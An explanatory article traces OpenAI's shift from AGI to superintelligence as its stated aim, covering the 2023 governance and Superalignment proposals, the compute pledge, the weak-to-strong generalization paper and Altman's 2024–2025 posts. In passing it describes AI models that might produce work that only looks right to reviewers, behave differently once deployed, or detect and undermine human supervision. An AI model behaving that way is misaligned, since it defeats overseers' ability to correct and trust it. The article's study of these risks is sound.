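# OpenAI's adoption of superintelligence as an explicit goal, 2023 to 2025

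## What did OpenAI say it was building before May 2023?

For most of its history, OpenAI, the American company best known for ChatGPT, said its purpose was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work better than people can. In 2023 it began to publish on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond AGI in ability, mainly as a danger to prepare for. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was shifting its aim to superintelligence. How big a change that was depends on what OpenAI had said before and on what the two terms mean.

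A group that included Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit research company whose donors had committed $1 billion, and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Brockman was chief technology officer and Sutskever was research director. In 2019 OpenAI set up a second entity, OpenAI LP, to raise more capital, as Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission*, a post published the same day. The nonprofit stayed in charge. According to OpenAI's February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the nonprofit could override any for-profit interest, and a cap limited what shareholders could earn.

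Altman had become chief executive in 2019. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, had 100 million monthly users two months later, and made the company famous. Sutskever was now chief scientist, and Jan Leike was head of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

### What the words mean

OpenAI defined AGI in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a machine has to do most of the work people are paid for, with little supervision, and do it better than they do. It doesn't have to think like a person or have experiences. OpenAI did not specify which people the machine has to beat, such as the average accountant or the best one, or how to add up the work. But someone could still roughly test whether a machine meets the definition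 by comparing its results with people's across a list of occupations.

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the idea widely known. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, which worked through the book online that autumn, quoted his definition as any intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks, in a Gresham College lecture, discussed another of Bostrom's versions, in which the comparison is with "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". This version requires a machine to beat the best humans, but in many domains rather than virtually all. Wilks (2019) noted that Bostrom conceded it was vague.

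Human-level AI is a separate, earlier stage in this scheme. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compared it to a railway station that the train might pass through without slowing down. He reported surveys of AI experts that defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is close to what OpenAI would later call AGI. The respondents together gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Bostrom warned that the samples were small and the opinions unreliable, and he himself expected a shorter gap.

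The two stages could blur in practice. The reading group's organiser pointed out that machines do not improve evenly, so if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be far better than people at many of those skills and might look "very super-human" on arrival.

OpenAI's own descriptions of superintelligence date from 2023. On 22 May, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever used the word for future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". On 5 July, in a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever explained that they had written about superintelligence rather than AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". They were unsure how fast the technology would develop, so they chose the harder target for their research.

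Both wordings define superintelligence by how far it exceeds AGI, but neither says how to measure the difference. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), a newsletter commentary from the week of the May post, made the same complaint, objecting that AGI "does all the work" in the definition but has no settled meaning either. The closest the May post comes to a measure is its opening forecast that within ten years AI systems might exceed expert skill in most domains and produce as much as one of today's largest corporations. As the same commentary observed, it is unclear whether that forecast describes AGI or superintelligence.

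An example shows how far apart the definitions can be. Suppose a company releases a system that works unattended as a bookkeeper, a translator, a call-centre agent and a programmer. In jobs that make up 60% of paid work, it makes somewhat fewer mistakes than the people who do them now. That system meets the Charter's definition of AGI. (If it only equalled those people, it would meet the definition in Bostrom's surveys but, read strictly, miss the Charter's, which requires it to outperform them.)

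The same system doesn't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because it is only slightly better than people and covers just over half of paid work. Bostrom had in mind nearly everything people use their minds for, paid or unpaid. If the system did those same jobs a hundred times better, it would still be too narrow, since it might be useless for designing an experiment or planning a campaign. Nobody could settle whether the improved system was "dramatically more capable" than AGI, because OpenAI never explained how much better counts as dramatic.

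OpenAI's stated alignment goal also changed around this time. In August 2022, *Our approach to alignment research* said the company aimed to make AGI "aligned with human values and follow human intent". Less than a year later, Leike and Sutskever asked how to ensure that "AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent". The later sentence refers to more capable systems and doesn't mention values, though it may be a mistake to read much into the missing mention of values, since the sentence is a one-line question.

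### Altman's warnings and the founding of OpenAI

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman published a two-part blog post on what he called superhuman machine intelligence. He was then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called the development of such intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

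Altman argued that a machine would not have to be malicious to be dangerous. Developers usually give a program something to optimise, which he called a fitness function, and programs often satisfy it in ways nobody predicted. Most goals, if one thinks about them long enough, could make use of resources that people are using. A system indifferent to people might therefore wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. Altman added that software able to improve itself could make progress look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", so he found it hard to hold a firm view on whether such machines were ten years away or a hundred.

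In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman guessed that superhuman machines were "probably still decades away" but asked governments to regulate their development anyway. He wanted regulators to monitor the groups working on it and to fund safety research. He suggested that past "a certain checkpoint", which he did not specify, they might allow development only on computers with no network connection, or require a human to approve each round of self-improvement. He also wrote that the first superhuman system should operate under a rule against harming humanity, but admitted that nobody knew how to implement one. He thought such a machine could solve many serious problems, but that this was "not the default case".

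The press treated this as one more call for AI regulation among many. Dataconomy covered the second post that week in *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). Neither post contains a plan to build the technology Altman was warning about, but within three months he was considering one. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message opens the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence that became public largely through Musk's lawsuit.

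When Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI in December 2015, they said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity. In the extreme case, they wrote, AI systems would "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task", which they called "human-level AI". They thought it could do great good or great damage. The announcement doesn't discuss AI beyond that level, and it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The 2016 mission statement from OpenAI's tax filings, which the software developer Simon Willison has reproduced, also refers to digital intelligence and to "safe AI technology". Altman went further in an interview about the new organisation. Asked whether its work could surpass human intelligence, he replied that he expected it would, and that everyone would be able to use the result.

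One sentence of the announcement exists in two versions. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, posted the press release the day it came out for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In her copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's page, the sentence now ends at "as possible". The two texts may have differed from the start, or someone may have changed the page later. The longer version, which makes safety a condition of spreading AI widely, better fits Altman's posts from the same year.

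### From the Charter to early 2023

In the Charter, OpenAI began using "AGI" instead of "digital intelligence" to describe its work. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) said more bluntly that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to do the research needed to make AGI safe.

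In the Charter, OpenAI also made the unusual commitment to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values and concern for safety and came close to building AGI first. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a possible trigger. All of these promises concern AGI. The Charter makes no similar promises about more advanced systems and does not use the word "superintelligence".

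Brockman and Sutskever repeated the definition in 2019, with "automated systems" in place of "highly autonomous systems". They wrote that companies already surpass what any individual can do, and that AGI would be like "a hyper-effective company", with correspondingly large benefits and risks. In 2023, they and Altman again compared future AI to a large corporation, this time in a post about superintelligence. These loose analogies are limited evidence, but they suggest that OpenAI's leaders had no clear boundary in mind between AGI and superintelligence.

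OpenAI's blog first used the word "superintelligence" in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in February 2023, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, which counted only two occasions by late May. The post also gave AGI a new definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which dropped the earlier requirements that AGI be autonomous and outperform people at most paid work. A machine that is generally smarter than people is much closer to Bostrom's idea of superintelligence than one that outperforms them at most paid jobs, so the new definition narrowed the gap between AGI and superintelligence, which the May post would widen again.

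Most of the post is about short-term plans to release models step by step, so that society can adapt, and to get outside audits before new releases. Superintelligence comes up near the end, in the discussion of the long term. OpenAI wrote that the first AGI "will be just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and that progress would probably continue past it. It said an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. OpenAI thought a slower transition would be easier to make safe, and that the leading developers might need to agree to slow down at critical moments. It singled out two dangers, a "misaligned superintelligent AGI" and an autocratic government with a decisive lead in superintelligence. OpenAI was describing superintelligence in the first phrase as a quality an AGI may have, but three months later it used the term for a class of systems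 beyond AGI.

In early 2023, OpenAI still proposed to build AGI, which superintelligence might follow. Its founding announcement, Charter and February 2023 post contain no commitment to build superintelligence. The February post called the transition to a world with superintelligence "perhaps the most important" project in human history, and a hopeful and scary one, but OpenAI hoped to contribute "an AGI aligned with such flourishing". Some observers nevertheless thought superintelligence had been the goal all along. *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, The Decoder's article on the May post, described it as the company's "real goal", if a distant one. Altman's writing from 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, gives that view some support because he plainly expected machines to pass human level, though expecting such machines is different from undertaking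 to build them.

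## What did OpenAI propose and promise about superintelligence in 2023?

On 22 May 2023 OpenAI published proposals for how governments and companies should control the development of superintelligence. On 5 July it announced a research team that would try to align superintelligent systems, and it pledged a share of its computing power to the problem.

### The May proposals

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it was "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert level within ten years, but gave no probability. They argued for acting early because of how large the danger could be, writing that "we can't just be reactive" given the possibility of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival).

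OpenAI wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and described two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a joint project and bring many existing efforts into it. Or the developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year, with a new international organisation backing the agreement. A yearly limit only works if everyone agrees on how to measure capability, and OpenAI didn't suggest a measure. A developer free to choose its own test could pick one on which its models improve slowly.

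The international organisation would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they released a system. OpenAI expected the world to need such a body "eventually". As steps towards it, OpenAI proposed that companies first adopt some of the agency's likely rules voluntarily, and that individual countries then enforce them. The agency would deal with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

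Inspectors can apply a compute threshold before a training run starts by counting chips, but they can't apply a capability threshold until there is a model to test. However, compute is a rough guide to danger, because developers keep learning to train more capable models with less of it.

OpenAI also called for technical research on making superintelligence safe, which it described as an open question. It asked governments to let companies and open-source projects build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold, but it compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies, so the exemption evidently covered everything it was selling at the time. This was convenient for OpenAI and for small developers, who would find licences and audits harder to afford.

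### Could anyone stop it?

Near the end of the post, OpenAI discussed "why we are building this technology at all". This comes close to saying that the company was already building superintelligence. "This technology" could mean AI in general, since the examples that follow are everyday ones such as education and personal productivity, but OpenAI soon referred to superintelligence by name.

OpenAI's first reason for building superintelligence was that it would lead to a much better world, with astonishing economic growth. Its second was that trying to prevent superintelligence would be risky and difficult. OpenAI argued that the benefits were enormous, the cost of building it was falling every year, more and more groups were trying, and it was part of the path technology was already on. Stopping it would therefore require "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might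 fail. Altman had reached much the same conclusion about AI in his 2015 email to Musk.

This argument is hard to reconcile with the proposal for an inspectorate in the same post. An agency that audits every project above a threshold has to find them all, including those whose owners want to stay hidden. OpenAI thought that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making this workable. But a ban would require finding the same projects, so if tracking compute is too weak to support a ban, it is probably too weak to support audits of unwilling developers.

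Falling compute requirements may explain part of the difference. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. In ten years it would need about 100, and inspectors would have to watch many small buildings instead of a few huge ones. A permanent ban might then require the kind of surveillance OpenAI had in mind. But the agency would face the same problem, because it would have to keep lowering any compute threshold.

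Incentives are a better explanation. A ban gives every developer a reason to cheat, whereas a developer that accepts audits can keep building. An inspectorate might also still work after a few failures, provided the developers who follow the rules stay ahead of those who don't, while a ban fails if even one developer cheats successfully.

So OpenAI had grounds for thinking that stopping superintelligence forever would be harder than regulating it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a pause of a few years, during which the necessary chips would still fill large data centres. OpenAI conceded much of this point by proposing a limit on yearly growth, because a limit of zero is a pause, and inspectors would monitor it in much the same way as any other limit. That July, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira made the case for pausing in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, a response to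 the new alignment team.

Even if nobody can stop superintelligence, the case for OpenAI building it depends on whether the company's participation improves the outcome. By taking part, OpenAI also adds to the number of builders and helps bring down the cost, two of the trends it cited as making superintelligence hard to stop.

### The Superalignment plan

In July, Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence "could arrive this decade" and could lead to human extinction. They admitted that nobody knew how to control it. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027.

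Their main worry was that the standard way of aligning AI would stop working. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the new team, gave the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human reviewers couldn't reliably judge whether the code was safe, or whether the assistant was answering questions about it honestly. A model trained on their judgments may learn to produce work that only looks right to them.

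In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever added that other assumptions might fail. Models might behave well in training but differently in use, or they might learn to detect and undermine human supervision.

Their solution was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of compute, so that AI would do most of the work of aligning more capable AI. OpenAI described three stages:

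- To train the researcher, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and would study how models extend what they learn from supervised tasks to tasks nobody can supervise.
- To validate it, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
- To stress-test the whole process, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught the worst of them.

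The plan is attractive because people only have to align a system about as capable as they are, and they can still check much of that system's work. But alignment research is difficult to check. Experts disagree about which results matter, and an automated researcher with a subtle flaw could pass that flaw on to the systems it helps align.

Leike and Sutskever would count the problem as solved only if they could convince other machine learning and safety researchers that it was.

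### A fifth of what?

OpenAI promised to put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" towards the problem during the following four years. Leike said on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He was right in mid-2023, but the words "to date" limit the pledge to a share of what OpenAI had secured by that July, however much it acquired afterwards.

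Because the pledge was for a fixed amount of compute, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's fleet as the fleet grew. To use invented figures, if OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, it pledged 20. If its fleet then tripled every year, it would have 300 units in 2024, 900 in 2025 and 2,700 in 2026. The 20 units would fall from 20% of the fleet to 6.7%, then 2.2%, then 0.74%. A fifth of the 2026 fleet would be 540 units, 27 times the amount pledged. The compute OpenAI had "secured" may have included chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the pledged amount larger but still fixed.

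It was easy to miss the qualification. Shapira, for instance, described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's compute resources.

The schedule was also unclear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, Kahn (2024) quoted a person familiar with the team who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

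### Training a strong model with a weak one

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization," published in December 2023, examined how people might supervise AI more capable than themselves. No such AI existed to experiment on, so the study used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman AI.

The experiment had three steps. Burns and colleagues first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large model on those flawed labels. Finally, they trained the same large model on correct answers instead, to see how well it could do. They called the resulting measure the performance gap recovered (PGR):

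PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling performance − weak performance)

If the small model gets 60% of answers right, the large model trained on its labels gets 70%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A PGR of zero means the large model did no better than the small model, and a PGR of 100% means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

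The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. The tasks were to answer 22 sets of language questions, solve chess puzzles, and predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, which is the job of a reward model.

The large models nearly always beat their supervisors. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap when it learned from a much weaker model at the level of GPT-2. On chess, the share recovered could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, it was usually only about 10%. That is the most worrying result, because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers align their products. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback, as it was used then, would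 probably work poorly on superhuman models.

Some simple changes helped. On the language tasks, the researchers rewarded the large model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, partly because the student copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. The researchers also tried working up through models of intermediate size, with each one labelling examples for the next. This method resembles the July plan, in which AI would help to align more capable AI. The method improved results on chess, made little difference in early tests on language tasks, and did not improve reward modelling.

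Burns and colleagues acknowledged that none of their methods worked in every setting, and they thought the experiment might be too easy in two respects. First, a future model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what people would say, and so at copying human mistakes, whereas the large models in the experiment had no special practice at imitating small ones. Second, the large models had probably seen similar questions, with good answers, in their original training data, whereas superhuman knowledge might be much harder to draw out because no person would have written it down. Kahn described the experiments as getting a weaker model to "control" a stronger one, which is too generous, because the experiments measured how often models gave correct answers and didn't test whether a model would obey its supervisor or try to mislead it.

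*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later identified similar constraints in theory, deriving upper and lower bounds on the strong model's errors in classification tasks. The main limits come from the quality of the weak model and the training objective. The weak model must perform well on new examples, and its confidence must match how often it is right. Developers must also avoid training the strong model for so long that it learns the weak model's mistakes. In a separate setting, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the strong model outperforms the weak one by at least the amount by which the two disagree. These results are encouraging for developers who can improve the weak model, but there may be little room for improvement when a person takes its place as the teacher.

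### The end of the team

By the time the paper appeared, the team had in effect lost Sutskever, one of its leaders. In November 2023 he voted, as a member of OpenAI's board, to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. He never came back to work, and people familiar with the team told Kahn that nobody else on it had the influence to win arguments about compute.

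Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. The company told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs. The team had lasted about ten months. Sutskever later founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

Leike publicly explained his resignation. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He thought OpenAI should put much more effort into preparing for its next generations of models, in areas such as security, monitoring and alignment. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

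A few days later Kahn reported, from half a dozen sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller share through the quarterly budget, and when it asked for extra capacity between budgets, executives routinely refused. Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while the other said it had existed from the start. All six spoke anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company, so readers can't judge how much each one knew. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike supported it under his own name. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

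Some people blamed the safety researchers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that people who come together because they believe a great evil is coming grow increasingly extreme until their employer sidelines them. The Decoder considered a related theory, that OpenAI's managers had stopped expecting very advanced AI soon and so were cutting the team's resources. It noted that John Schulman, the co-founder who took over Leike's role, thought AGI might be near, which didn't fit this theory.

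Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said OpenAI had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing models in development and less on theories about controlling future ones.

On 22 July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked Altman whether the company would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research and, if not, what the percentage was. Altman posted on 1 August that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. NDTV reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the senators OpenAI would keep its promise over multiple years. He also maintained that OpenAI had never meant the compute for one team alone.

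The original wording partly supports Altman. In July 2023 OpenAI assigned the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it also distinguished this work from its existing efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer. Altman later described the pledge as covering safety across the whole company, which made it much easier to keep because work on current products could then count towards it. Under a strict reading, OpenAI could also still keep the original promise by providing most of the compute before July 2027. If its fleet has grown anything like the one in the example above, that would take a small fraction of its current compute.

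By August 2024 Schulman had left too, as had Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who had all worked on the weak-to-strong paper, according to Fortune (2024). With Leike and Sutskever, at least five of the paper's twelve authors had left.

OpenAI has since reorganised its safety work again. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had merged safety with research in July 2026 under a new vice-president post, and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the leaders of research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the new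 head of safety.

The idea of an automated researcher has outlasted the team. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cited OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. He thought it could take between several months and several years. He also wrote that alignment was still difficult, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

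## When and why did superintelligence become OpenAI's stated aim?

Four months after OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, Altman began writing about superintelligence again, this time mainly as something to look forward to. In four posts between September 2024 and December 2025, he went from predicting it to describing OpenAI as a company devoted to it. The first three appeared on his own websites, and OpenAI published the last.

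### What Altman wrote

In "The Intelligence Age", posted on 23 September 2024, Altman argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had worked and kept improving predictably with scale. He wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". He added that it might take longer, but he was confident "we'll get there". He called for far more chips and energy, warning that AI would otherwise become a scarce resource that people fought wars over.

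Altman expected some disruption to jobs. But Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) pointed out that he didn't respond to the fear that a superintelligent AI could turn against its creators, although he had co-written a post about existential risk sixteen months earlier. He also didn't commit OpenAI to building superintelligence, since the "we" who would get there could mean humanity in general.

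In *Reflections*, posted on his blog on 5 January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence". He wrote that superintelligent tools could speed up science far beyond what people can manage alone, and so make everyone richer.

Altman gave no date for superintelligence and didn't define it. He mentioned the need for "great care", but he described the safety method OpenAI already used for ChatGPT, which was to release systems gradually and learn from how people use them. That works when people can tell what went wrong. OpenAI researchers had warned in 2023 that people might be unable to judge the work of a superhuman system, and Altman didn't explain how gradual release would solve this problem.

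Sam Altman went further in *The Gentle Singularity*, posted on 10 June 2025, writing that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. He wrote that OpenAI was many things, "but before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". The singularity in the title is a hypothetical point at which technology advances too fast for people to foresee what comes next.

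Alignment comes up again in this post. Altman suggested solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheaper and more widely available, so that no single person, company or country held too much of it. He didn't say who would decide that the problem was solved, or what OpenAI would do if it was ready to build superintelligence before then.

Sam Altman's view of self-improving AI had softened since 2015, when he feared it could make progress "go vertical". By 2025 he called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and was reassuring about it, writing that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

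OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), an anniversary post signed by Altman and dated 11 December, mentions superintelligence in one sentence, which says he believed OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence" in ten more years. This is his strongest claim about whether the company would succeed, but it is a forecast rather than a stated aim. A few lines later he restated the mission in its old terms, which were to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

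### How soon?

Altman's phrase "a few thousand days" is vague. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*, converted 2,000 days into 5.5 years and 5,000 into just under 14. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, thought anything short of 10,000 days might qualify, which would extend the forecast to February 2052.

Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, was a little more definite in October 2025. He said deep learning systems might be less than a decade away from superintelligence, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. The table lists these forecasts alongside those from 2023.

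| Made | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "Conceivable" that AI exceeds expert skill in most domains within ten years | May 2033 |
| July 2023 | Superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | End of 2029 |
| September 2024 | "Possible" in a few thousand days | March 2030 (2,000 days), December 2032 (3,000) or June 2038 (5,000) |
| October 2025 | "Possible" in less than a decade | Before October 2035 |
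| December 2025 | "Almost certain" in ten more years | December 2035 |

The stated probability of superintelligence rose from "conceivable" to "almost certain", but the predicted dates did not get closer. Even 2,000 days from Altman's essay falls just after the end of the decade that Leike and Sutskever had in mind. Part of the rise in probability comes from allowing more time. Someone who thought in 2023 that superintelligence might arrive by 2033 could reasonably be more confident about 2035 without having learned anything new.

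Altman made bolder-sounding forecasts in interviews. He told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if no model could "do things that we ourselves cannot do" by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). He later said that data centres might hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*. Neither is clearly a forecast of superintelligence, because a model could do one thing that nobody can do and be mediocre at the rest, and the capacity in data centres could come from a vast number of merely competent AI systems.

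### Dating the adoption

The best date for OpenAI's adoption of superintelligence as its goal is January 2025, when Altman announced in "Reflections", on the company's behalf, that the goal was changing. A case can also be made for May 2023, when OpenAI's leaders came close to saying that they were already building superintelligence, but the company's declared goal was still AGI. "The Gentle Singularity" later used the new goal to describe what OpenAI was.

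On 20 January, two weeks after "Reflections", Altman dismissed as hype the rumours that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). So he was announcing a goal, and did not want people to think that OpenAI was close to reaching it.

Then, on 9 February, Altman (2025) published "Three Observations", a post entirely about AGI. He opened it with the company's AGI mission and called AGI, "in some sense", just another tool. The post gave no indication that OpenAI had a new aim.

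OpenAI's conduct that year also suggests that it had more than one goal. In September 2025, less than four months after "The Gentle Singularity", it launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. Altman later said on a podcast that OpenAI had spread itself too thin. According to Long Yue's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* ("Altman reviews OpenAI's hardest year"), he explained that at the start of 2025 the company feared its revenue would not keep up with its huge purchases of compute, so it went into consumer apps and media to make use of the chips. OpenAI has since begun to wind down Sora and its web browser, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), and Altman has admitted that the company fell behind in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

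Altman declared superintelligence to be OpenAI's aim in January 2025. OpenAI did not reorganise itself around that aim at the time, and its formal mission had still not changed by December 2025.

### Why the aim changed

The explanation closest to Altman's own is that OpenAI had made a technical advance. In September 2024 it released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers can improve these models' results by using more compute on each answer, as well as on training. OpenAI announced a stronger successor, o3, that December. Altman opened "Reflections" by calling these models "the next paradigm", and in June 2025 he said the insights that led to GPT-4 and o3 were hard-won and "will take us very far".

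"Three Observations" contains the economic version of this argument. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If ten times the resources add one unit of intelligence, for example, three more units take a thousand times the resources. This would soon become a terrible investment if every unit were worth the same. The argument therefore depends on Altman's further claim that the value of intelligence grows faster than exponentially as intelligence rises in equal steps. He gave no figures to support it. If he was right, though, a developer that reaches AGI has a strong economic reason to keep building more intelligent models.

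This explanation fits the timing well, but the confidence may have been exaggerated. In a later Forbes profile, Altman said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days afterwards called this a "spiritual" statement. He conceded that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", as The Verge noted in *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. If OpenAI still needed that many breakthroughs, it didn't yet know how to build AGI, at least in the sense that most readers of "Reflections" would have understood.

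Sceptics pointed to money as a motive. When Altman published "The Intelligence Age", OpenAI was reportedly about to raise some $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion. Axios observed that this gave him "plenty of incentive" to describe how valuable AI could become. The round raised $6.6 billion, according to Windows Central. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman’s quest for cheap AI power*, read the essay as a challenge to the world to build data centres and chip factories, and noted reports of talks with MGX, an investment fund backed by the United Arab Emirates. Siegler thought governments were the main audience, since the UN General Assembly was about to start its annual debate. Futurism also pointed to money when discussing "Reflections", in which Altman wrote that OpenAI had not expected to need "such a crazy amount of capital".

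The need for money surely affected what Altman emphasised, and it explains the passages on infrastructure better than anything else does. It explains the new aim less well, because OpenAI had been raising money since 2015, and for most of that time promising AGI was enough. The motive also does not show that Altman was insincere, because someone who really expected to build superintelligence would have needed the money too.

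The role of competition is harder to assess. Sutskever had founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, so researchers who wanted to work on superintelligence could now join a company named after it. VentureBeat mentioned his start-up in its coverage of "The Intelligence Age". In "Reflections", Altman complained that some colleagues had "split off" to become competitors. Rival chief executives were also making striking predictions. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps a list of AI forecasts on his website, records that Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of superintelligence "as early as 2026".

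Meta's plans for a superintelligence lab only became public in June 2025, so they can't explain the January announcement. They may have given Altman a reason to call OpenAI a superintelligence research company that June, when Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's staff, but this is a guess based on the dates. Altman named neither rival in any of the four posts, and OpenAI had been using the word "superintelligence" before either lab existed.

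The last explanation is that "AGI" had become an awkward name for the goal. On 4 December 2024, a month before "Reflections", Altman said at a New York Times conference that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less". In the same answer, quoted by Alex Heath in The Verge, he said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI had expressed "actually don't come at the AGI moment", and that there would be "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence.

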